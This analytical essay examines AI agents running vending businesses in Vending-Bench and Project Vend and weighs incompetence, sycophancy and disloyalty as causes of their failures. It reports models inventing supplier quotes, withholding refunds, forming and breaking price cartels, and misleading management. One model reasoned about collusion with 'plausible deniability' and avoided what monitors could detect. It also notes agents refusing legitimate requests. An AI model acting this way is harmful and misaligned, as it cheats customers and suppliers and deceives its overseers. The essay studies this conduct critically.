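Customers also lost money. Opus 4.6 promised refunds that it didn't pay, and at the end of the year it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies, noting that it had saved hundreds of dollars. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 never lied to customers directly but deliberately ignored messages from those who were owed refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, or about $1.42 per simulated year.

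Andon Labs accepts asking for a low price as normal negotiation but objects to claiming a price history that doesn't exist. One could still defend the false quotes as hard bargaining, especially in a market where some suppliers cheat. That defence doesn't apply to the refunds, because the customers were not bargaining with anyone.

### Cartels in the Arena

Customers in the Arena almost always buy from the cheapest machine, which drives prices down and gives the agents a strong reason to agree not to compete. Opus 4.6 made such a deal with all three of its rivals, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. An email quoted by Inc. proposed charging $2.50 for soda, crisps and sweets and $3.00 for water. Futurism reports that the price of water rose to $3 and that Opus congratulated itself. Opus also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later.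 When rivals ran desperately short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

These agreements tend to break down because each member can gain by cheating. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two rivals not to charge less than $2.15 for bottled drinks, which cost them $1.50 each. It then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

Suppose customers want 30 bottles a day and split evenly between machines with the same price. While all three agents charge $2.15, each sells ten bottles and makes $6.50. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20, and the others make nothing. Once the others match its price, each agent sells ten bottles again and makes $6.40. Sol has made an extra $12.70 for one day by cheating, and makes 10 cents a day less from then on if nobody cuts the price again. If the agents keep undercutting each other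 down to $1.55, each makes only 50 cents a day.

Opus matched the $2.14 the next day. Sol then complained to the management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

Opus 5 soon outdid it, proposing or joining a cartel in all six games and breaking 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. It tried to divide the market by type of product, so that each machine would have some goods to itself. It also began selling wholesale to its rivals, offered discounts only to those who charged the retail prices it specified, and threatened a price war against those who refused. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later moved towards similar arrangements anyway, according to TechRepublic.

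Claude Fable 5 had shown the same mix of scruples and collusion in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model wrote in its reasoning that fixing prices was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival and reasoned that this could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It was the only model to initiate price collusion in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations, but GPT-5.5 accepted none.

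Five games are very few, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose something improper. Andon Labs checked for this and found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's. The difference between the models is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

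Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in September, rejected it every time and never took part. This was an improvement, but the model still acted dishonestly by inventing quotes and refusing refunds.

### Did dishonesty earn the money?

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and Andon Labs found no cases of it lying about refunds or deceiving suppliers. It also did much worse than recent Opus and Sonnet models when it ran a vending machine alone. These results alone do not show that its honesty caused the worse performance.

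The details don't support this. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership", which is more than Opus 4.6's average year-end bank balance. It left its machine mostly empty for long periods and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and defended this as premium positioning after sales had stopped. An honest shopkeeper can avoid all of these mistakes. Backlist reproduces a post about the model's system card (its developer's published account of its abilities and risks) that lists weak resistance to adversarial agents among the model's failings.

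Opus 4.8's honesty might partly explain another of its weaknesses, which was paying suppliers about twice the price that Opus 4.7 negotiated. Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers, but it may also have bargained better.

Andon Labs suspects that much of the decline came from forgetting. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, filled its context window sooner and compressed its history more than twice as often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. This suggests that honesty wasn't the main problem, since a lower setting doesn't obviously make a model less honest.

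Other models' results support the same conclusion. Fable 5 went back to deceiving suppliers but still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting. In the Arena, it finished behind GPT-5.5 and the better-behaved Opus 4.8. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 there in April with what OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called clean tactics. Altman was praising his own company's product, but Andon Labs also found that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real. Astra, which never lied, has the highest solo score.

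Andon Labs attributes the best results to two habits. The top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, and they find goods at good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for better suppliers. Lying can help a model get good prices, and it clearly did when a supplier matched an invented quote. But a model that can keep a business going for a year can earn most of this money without lying. To measure how much the lies added to profits, someone would have to run the same model twice, once with an instruction not to deceive anyone, and compare the balances.

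### Who paid for it

Suppose an agent uses a false quote to buy 200 cans at $1.00 instead of $1.35. It also ignores $40 of valid refund requests and joins a cartel that adds 50 cents to the price of 300 drinks. The owner is $260 better off, while the supplier has lost $70 and the customers have lost $190. The higher price will also have stopped some people from buying a drink, a loss that benefits nobody.

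None of this is a self-interest loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense, because the agent didn't pursue its own ends at the owner's expense. The shop's earnings, V, rose by $260. If V* is what a competent and honest shopkeeper would have earned, the agency loss fell by the same amount. Agency loss measures only harm to the principal, so it can fall even when the agent does a lot of harm to others. When Claudius sold a tungsten cube below cost, the owner lost money and an employee gained, whereas the invented quotes and withheld refunds benefited the owner at other people's expense.

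Rivals can gain or lose. Cartel members profit at customers' expense as long as their agreement holds. When Sol broke its agreement, it took sales from Opus. A rival that follows bad advice to use an expensive supplier loses money.

This evidence isn't enough to call these agents loyal. Some of them may have cared about a high score and not about the owner. The score in the simulation was the owner's bank balance, so an agent that wanted to win would have acted much like one that wanted to serve the owner. The two could act differently in a real shop, for example if the owner judged the agent by monthly sales and the agent found it could raise them by selling at a loss.

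In two incidents in the July games, the agents came closer to acting against the people in charge. Sol's complaint about Opus misled the management about who had broken the agreement. Opus planned to install a second machine, although its assignment was to run one. Neither incident seems to have cost the owner anything.

A real owner would also face costs that the simulation leaves out. In the simulation, sales depend on factors such as price and weather. If they don't also depend on how customers were treated before, an agent can refuse every refund and sell just as many drinks the next day. Some real customers would go elsewhere, dispute the charge with their bank or write a bad review. Real suppliers also talk to each other, and one that discovers an invented quote may refuse credit or discounts in future.

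The legal risk is harder to see in the accounts because it usually costs nothing and occasionally costs a great deal. Suppose the conduct that earned the extra $260 also carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $50,000 bill for fines and lawyers. The expected cost is $500, so the agent leaves the owner $240 worse off on average. But in 99 years out of 100, the accounts would show only the extra $260. An owner who looks only at the balance would probably keep the agent and might give it more machines.

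If the agent took this risk because it underestimated the danger while trying to serve the owner, the fine would be a loss from incompetence. Such an underestimate seems less likely when the model has just named the law it is about to break. But a model may name a law and still underestimate how much breaking it could cost the company.

### Simulated customers and a profit-only prompt

The models often knew they were in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that cheats simulated customers might still treat real ones properly.

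Petersson answers, according to Inc. Russia, that people usually understand the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that models do. This is a fair reason for caution, though it doesn't show that the models would misbehave in a real shop. Some models have instead treated a simulation as real. In the first Vending-Bench, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to report simulated fees to the real FBI.

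Fable 5 lied and colluded, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The fraud would also have hurt nobody, so if awareness of the simulation had removed the model's scruples, it should have agreed to the fraud too. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoids what a monitor could easily detect rather than what would do the most harm. Quiet price collusion and soft deception are harder to flag than outright fraud. Alternatively, training may have dealt with fraud more thoroughly because it is a more familiar kind of request.

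Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it feared the consequences. It rejected one proposal as risky and probably against the rules. In another run, it considered whether a rival could report it, decided that the rules allowed coordinating prices, and raised its main drinks by about 34%. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had turned down collusion, saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Both models would behave honestly while someone was watching, but only Sonnet's stated reason still applies when the agent thinks that nobody will check. That reason may not be the real one, since a model can easily write about integrity whatever its motives.

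The instructions are the other obvious excuse. Andon Labs told the agents that only the bank balance counted, and at least in the Opus 4.6 test it told them to do whatever it took. A new employee given those orders might well conclude that the firm wanted him to bluff its suppliers. This is Hendry's problem of a principal who doesn't state his objective clearly, and whoever wrote the prompt is partly to blame for the results.

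But the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 and Astra had the same goal and earned good money without inventing quotes. Claudius's instructions in 2025 also told it to make a profit, and it gave away a tungsten cube. Differences in training presumably explain much of the variation in behavior. Andon Labs believes that models want to misbehave if their training environment rewards it, and then find ways to avoid thinking of themselves as bad. The Vending-Bench runs don't test that, because they involve only finished models.

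Training can also make a model look honest on one measure but not on another. TechFeed notes that in July Anthropic described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. That could be consistent with the Arena results. A company's average may cover thousands of situations in which lying gains the model nothing, while in the Arena the model deals with rivals and suppliers and manages a bank balance for a year. The researchers concede that Vending-Bench provides only individual observations, which are a weak basis for ranking models by trustworthiness.

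An owner worried about invented quotes could start by forbidding them in the prompt. Andon Labs' office agents gave discounts even when told not to, so the owner would still have to compare the agent's emails with the prices it actually paid.

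## Does the evidence point to incompetence?

The models that invented quotes in 2026 made money for the owner at other people's expense. Claudius did the opposite, and the simplest explanation is that it was trying to run the shop well and wasn't very good at it. The argument for blaming incompetence runs as follows:

1. The agents lost money for their owners.
2. They gained nothing by it.
3. They professed the owner's goal, and often corrected course when someone reminded them of it.
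4. Information and procedures reduced the losses more than pressure did.
5. The losses therefore came mainly from incompetence.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if all four premises are true. An agent that cared more about its customers than about its owner would also lose money, gain nothing from doing so and talk about profit. Whether we should think the agents were like this depends mostly on how we interpret their sycophancy.

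### Losses and gains

The agents clearly lost money in Claudius's first month and in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. But Anthropic's shop had mostly stopped losing money by the end of 2025, and many newer models multiply their opening balance in simulation. Rent and wages explain most of the San Francisco store's losses, so it is a poor example of incompetence. After five months it had taken in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs paid to run the model, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report. The evidence for incompetence is strongest in particular trades, such as the metal cubes, where the agent's own decision cost the owner money.

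Nobody has reported an agent keeping any money for itself. Andon Labs also looked for signs that the agents running its office machines were seeking subtler gains. The agents tried to win new markets and customers, as a growing business would, but the company never saw one collect sensitive information from customers or resist maintenance.

A gain doesn't have to be money, though. The agent that ran the $1 Happy Hour had trust scores to maximise, and a model trained to win approval might similarly value a customer's thanks. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that it is natural to treat such agents as maximising utility, because developers explicitly train them to optimise objective functions. On that view, an agent could be pursuing a gain that nobody at the shop thought to count. But if any pleasant reply counts as a gain, almost every sale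 involves one and the premise can't be tested. This view also doesn't explain the Irn-Bru offer well, because Claudius passed up both the profit and the customer's gratitude.

### Professed aims and reminders

An agent told to make a profit will talk about profit regardless of what it does. Seymour Cash, for example, demanded a 50% margin and then approved more than 800 requests for lenient treatment.

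Private notes are somewhat better evidence. Andon Labs gave its agents a place to write notes, told them nobody else could see what they wrote, and then read it. It also asked the agents every day to reflect on their goals and actions. A hidden aim might well have shown up in the notes or reflections, and Andon Labs reported none. A clever agent could have guessed that someone was reading. But one agent agreed to sell MacBooks to an impostor for $5, so it probably wasn't suspicious enough to guess this.

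An agent that corrects course after a reminder may have forgotten its goal, or it may be like a clerk who stops giving his friends discounts when the owner walks in. Andon Labs found that reminders worked even when they came from well-meaning customers, who had no power to punish the agent. That counts against the comparison with the clerk, but it is not strong evidence of loyalty, because an agent that returns to the owner's interests when a customer mentions them may just be following the last thing it read.

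Claudius brought back its discount codes within days of ending them, either because it forgot or because it could not refuse customers for long.

### Information against pressure

The fourth premise is best supported for ordinary sales. Claudius quoted higher prices and longer waits once it had to research both, which suggests it had been guessing. The comparison with pressure is weaker because the pressure came only from Seymour Cash, which soon agreed with Claudius about most things.

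According to Anthropic's assessment of the second phase, Claudius got much better at good-faith business, such as finding goods and setting prices with a margin, but its eagerness to please still made it an easy target for staff who set out to trick it. If ignorance had caused both kinds of loss, better information should have reduced both. The evidence therefore supports incompetence as the cause of the bad quotes, but it doesn't explain the giveaways.

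### Generous by mistake or on purpose

When a customer talks an agent into a sale below cost, the loss is due to incompetence if the agent misjudged the cost or wrongly expected the customer to come back often enough to make up for the loss. If the agent knowingly put the customer ahead of the owner, it was disloyal, although it took nothing for itself.

The formula for agency loss counts such disloyalty as self-interest in a broad sense, but treating it as a third category makes more sense here. The usual remedies for self-interest, such as a bonus or a share of the profits, wouldn't change the behavior of an agent that doesn't want money.

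*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the duty of loyalty requires all the benefits of an agent's actions to go to the principal, so an agent that puts its own values first can breach that duty without earning any money. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists collusion between an agent and a third party separately from an agent's pursuit of its own interests. Claudius's discounts look a little like collusion, but the word implies that Claudius understood what it was doing to the owner.

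*Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that a reply can be honest and useful to the other party and still harm the principal. The paper defines a loyal agent as one that doesn't let outsiders infer the principal's private information and doesn't let manipulated information sway its decisions. A well-meaning but gullible agent would fail the second requirement, so this definition can't separate disloyalty from incompetence.

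The best evidence that the agents made honest mistakes is that they boasted about terrible deals. The Happy Hour agent announced "LEGENDARY business impact!" when it sold the Cybertruck for $1, and told Ben he had made a "Brilliant business move" when he paid for his credit with credit. But it was talking to the customers who had just got the bargains, and it could have written much the same to flatter them. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes that social sycophancy, which includes excessive praise, need not involve any change in a model's underlying judgment.

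The same agent's message to Andon Labs is more convincing evidence of incompetence, because it listed Ben's worthless payment as a major cash injection when there was no customer to flatter. The agent could still have been trying to make its record look better. It may also have recognised that the truck was a bad deal, since it gave Adam only six out of ten for business in the message that sold him the truck, while Ben got ten. But nobody knows what these scores meant to the agent, so they are weak evidence.

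The breakdowns in the first Vending-Bench show that agents could fail badly even with no customer to please. That makes incompetence more plausible as a general explanation, but it does not explain why an agent that is coping well gives a customer a discount.

Luna's treatment of its staff is a newer and in some ways better test, because the employees wanted ordinary favours and were not trying to break anything. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the store. It answered 27 late arrivals with a version of "no worries". When a worker who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it by Venmo, although it had no Venmo account.

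Luna was less generous to shoppers than to its staff. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25, etailment reported. Perhaps this was because nobody was asking Luna for anything when it set the book's price, whereas an employee who wanted a day off wrote to it directly. Luna's behavior looks more like a tendency to say yes to whoever asks than like incompetence, because an agent that was simply bad with money would also have turned down some reasonable requests from its staff.

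It might still be a sensible policy taken too far. Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told the New York Times that happy employees may be among the most important factors in success, and many human managers would agree. But a manager who believed this would check that someone could open the store. Luna either failed to check or did not mind, and its replies don't show which.

### Research on sycophancy

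Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is a preference that models learn in training or an error in how they weigh what people tell them. Most of their studies concern questions of fact, so the findings apply only partly to a model running a shop.

The case for a learned preference starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that this training increases agreement with false beliefs when answers that agree with those beliefs are overrepresented among the highly rewarded ones.

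In a simple case, suppose that a share p of a model's answers to some question agree with the user's mistake, and that training makes each of these k times as likely relative to the others. The new share is

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 1.5, agreement rises to about 27% when p = 20%, but only to about 1.5% when p = 1%. Training therefore does little harm where the model was already sure of the answer. This makes the Cybertruck harder to explain by RLHF alone, since a model can hardly have doubted that a truck costs more than $1.

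One definition of sycophancy excludes "competency failures", which arise even when the user has expressed no view. By that definition, GPT-4o mini's low prices in the first Vending-Bench were a competency failure, because customers could not ask for a bargain.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, examined the internal workings of twelve open models to test whether a sycophantic model fails to detect a user's mistake, which he would call a competence failure, or detects it and agrees anyway. In each model, largely the same attention heads (small components that pass information between parts of a text) carried a signal that a statement was wrong, whether or not a user was pressing the model to agree. Switching these heads off in one small model raised the rate at which it agreed with users' mistakes from 28% to 81%, but hardly changed its accuracy on plain factual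 questions. Pandey concluded that the models detect the error and override it.

We might call a shopkeeper disloyal if the same were true of them. But Pandey does not claim that the models knowingly intend anything, and he tested only single exchanges. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also objects that his method contrasts correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably reflect truth and falsehood rather than the user's opinion itself.

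The case for an error of judgment comes from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026). The researchers asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 5, questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models accepted the claim from users, but far more often when it came from an apparently credible source. When a user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers followed the source more often than the user.

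Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see their answers or that only an independent grader would. A model that wanted the user's approval should have agreed less when only the grader would see its answer, but the user's false claim had about the same effect either way. The researchers therefore think that sycophancy comes from giving the user's word too much weight. An agent with this fault could lose a lot of money while trying to serve its owner.

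These results fit the customers' lies better than the discounts. Someone who claimed that Claudius had already promised a price was offering false information, and the forged board documents in the newsroom looked like a credible source. Seymour Cash stopped the earlier free promotion but later gave way to the documents, roughly as one would expect from this research. Obeying a forged order is mainly an error of judgment, because it would have been right to obey a real one.

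A customer who pleads for a discount gives the agent hardly any new information. Granting the discount resembles social sycophancy more than a factual mistake, and Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the two share a mechanism. Pandey likewise found that agreement on matters of opinion used many of the same attention heads, but in a different way. Neither study therefore shows why Claudius gave away a tungsten cube.

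An agent is sometimes right to give way to a user. *BASIL* (2025) warns that common tests of sycophancy may count a change of mind as a failure even when it is a rational response to real evidence in the user's remark. For example, a customer told Claudius that the Coke Zero was free in the next fridge, and the shop would have done better if Claudius had listened.

It may also be hard to fix this fault without making the agent stubborn. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion in only 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also adopted a credible source's suggestion in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet, although half of that source's suggestions were correct. A shopkeeper like that would resist a customer who wants a discount but might also ignore the employee who knows about the onion law.

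The experiment closest to a shop is in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), which tested 13 models as agents for clients. For example, the seller of a used car told the agent the lowest acceptable price and asked it to keep this secret. The other party then pressed for information or a better deal. Li and Shi call giving in to this pressure adversarial sycophancy, and attribute it to the same training that makes models defer to users.

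Nine of the 13 models did reasonably well, failing their clients in at most 19.5% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused the client's legitimate requests. The split was by individual release rather than by company, so training as an assistant does not inevitably make a model give everything away. On a second set of problems, though, the better group still revealed a private limit, such as the lowest price, in 9% of conversations. Instructions to be loyal did not solve this, because fewer leaks came with more unnecessary refusals. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate for people. The conversations were also much shorter than the weeks of messages in the newsroom.

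*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a paper on bargaining, also distinguishes bad reasoning from trained agreeableness, which it names as a possible reason why agents concede too early. Neither explanation is settled. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) says that researchers still don't understand well how the changes that training makes inside a model produce sycophancy. In the shops, bad judgment seems the better explanation when customers lied, but trained agreeableness seems more likely when they merely asked. Whether that agreeableness amounts to disloyalty depends on whether the agent understood what its generosity cost, which nobody knows for most of the discounts.

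### Weaknesses in the evidence

No human manager has run one of these office shops under the same pressure. The people who played the simulations for comparison never had to deal with customers who argued. Andon Labs wrote that a human would never sell a Cybertruck for $1, which is surely right, and many people would stop reading messages about communism after the first 20. But human shopkeepers do give discounts to friends and fall for forged documents. Hiring someone to run the shop over Slack for a month, without telling the customers, would have been fairly easy and would have shown how much of the loss a person would have avoided.

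The customers were also unusual. Andon Labs reported several attempts a day to trick the agent at each of its seven sites, and admitted that this might make the experiment less realistic. If an agent gave way to one attempt in 200, and each site faced three attempts a day, customers would succeed about once every ten days across the seven sites. An ordinary shop that faced one attempt a month would be tricked about once every 17 years. Such an agent might be adequate for the ordinary shop, as long as customers didn't learn how to trick it.

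The number of runs is also small. Each office shop is a single run, and Backlund and Petersson ran most of their simulations five times per model. Five runs without a breakdown would not prove much, because a model that breaks down in 45% of runs would still have no breakdowns in about one in 20 sets of five.

People also remember the fish and the PlayStation better than an ordinary sale of crisps. Andon Labs' safety report contains eight examples, but its machines had taken in more than $14,000, which is about 2,800 sales if the average sale was $5. The examples show what can go wrong, but to estimate his losses an owner would also need to know what share of requests the agents handled sensibly, and nobody has published that.

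Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and its partner Andon Labs. Anthropic wrote that many of Claudius's mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding. That explanation suits a developer because it suggests that the model itself is sound. Andon Labs sells the idea of businesses run by agents, and Barmann saw little purpose in its store beyond marketing. Still, neither company hid its failures, and funny failures may have brought more publicity than a quiet profit would have. Outsiders also confirmed at least one weakness when the newsroom's journalists talked the agent into giving its stock away.

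Press reports are not always reliable either. Entrepreneur wrote that Luna had lost $62,000 after four months, but etailment reported that a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left after five. One of them may have confused the loss with the balance, or they may have counted different expenses.

### Little to gain in a snack shop

Human checks limited both the losses and the agents' chances to enrich themselves. Claudius could not pay for anything without a person, and its emails in the first phase reached only Andon Labs. It also had no account of its own and nothing obvious to buy for itself.

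Good behaviour under these conditions is weak evidence of good motives. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model would put itself first if it had a good opportunity. If a selfish model would find nothing worth taking in 95% of such shops, a clean record should lower our estimate only to about 19%. If the shop had offered an opportunity that a selfish model would take 90% of the time, the same record would lower it to about 2%.

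The checks also catch clumsy mistakes more easily than well-concealed selfishness. A person who approves purchases will notice an order for a truck, but may miss that an agent

chose a slightly worse supplier for reasons of its own. A competent agent would be better at hiding such a choice than Claudius was. Reading the model's internal states might help, but *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that an owner still could not reliably infer the agent's intentions from them.

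The 2026 simulations offered little opportunity of this kind either, because the agents were scored on the owner's bank balance. An agent would have much more to gain if it controlled its own computing budget, or if the owner used its reports to decide whether to replace it. Anthropic warned in 2025 that more capable and autonomous AIs may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. Project Vend provides little evidence about how likely that is.

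### The main cases by cause

| Case | Who benefited | What the agent appeared to believe | Loss to the owner | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Employees who bought them | The price was fine, though it had not checked the cost | Realised | Incompetence |
| $100 offer for Irn-Bru | Nobody | The message was a suggestion for later | Forgone | Incompetence |
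| Discount codes and free items | Customers | The discounts were unwise, at least when someone said so | Realised and forgone | Sycophancy, with the motive unclear |
| Happy Hour credit and Cybertruck | Customers, mostly on paper | These were excellent deals | Mostly averted, though the fate of the credit is unknown | Incompetence, made worse by sycophancy |
| MacBooks for $5 | Nobody in the end | An Andon Labs employee had asked | Averted | Faulty scaffolding and poor judgment |
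| Free stock after the forged board documents | Newsroom staff | The board had stopped all for-profit sales | Realised | Misjudged authority under long pressure |
| Invented Venmo account | Nobody, or possibly a stranger | The account existed | Unknown | Incompetence |
| Invented safety inspection | Nobody | It did not have the document | None reported | A knowing falsehood to please the person asking |
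| Vending machine declared closed | Nobody | The business had ended | A small realised loss and a larger forgone one | Incompetence |
| Time off that closed the store | Employees | The absences were no problem | Forgone | Sycophancy or a failure to check the schedule |
| Café without pastries | Nobody | Less waste would save money | Forgone | Incompetence |
| Invented quotes in simulation | The owner | The quoted prices were false | None | Dishonesty towards suppliers |

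Incompetence explains most of the cases in which nobody was asking the agent for a favour. The cause of the discounts and the time off remains unclear, but an experiment could narrow it down. In half the cases where an agent is about to grant a discount, the software could show it exactly how much the owner will lose. In an independently chosen half, the software could show it a message saying that the customer will never learn who made the decision.

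If the agent stopped giving discounts once it saw the loss, it probably had not understood what they cost. If it stopped only when the customer could not know who had given the discount, it probably had wanted approval. If it kept giving them in every case, it was either putting the customer first or giving far too much weight to a request. Testing this would take a few hundred discount requests, and Anthropic's employees would probably have made that many in the first month.
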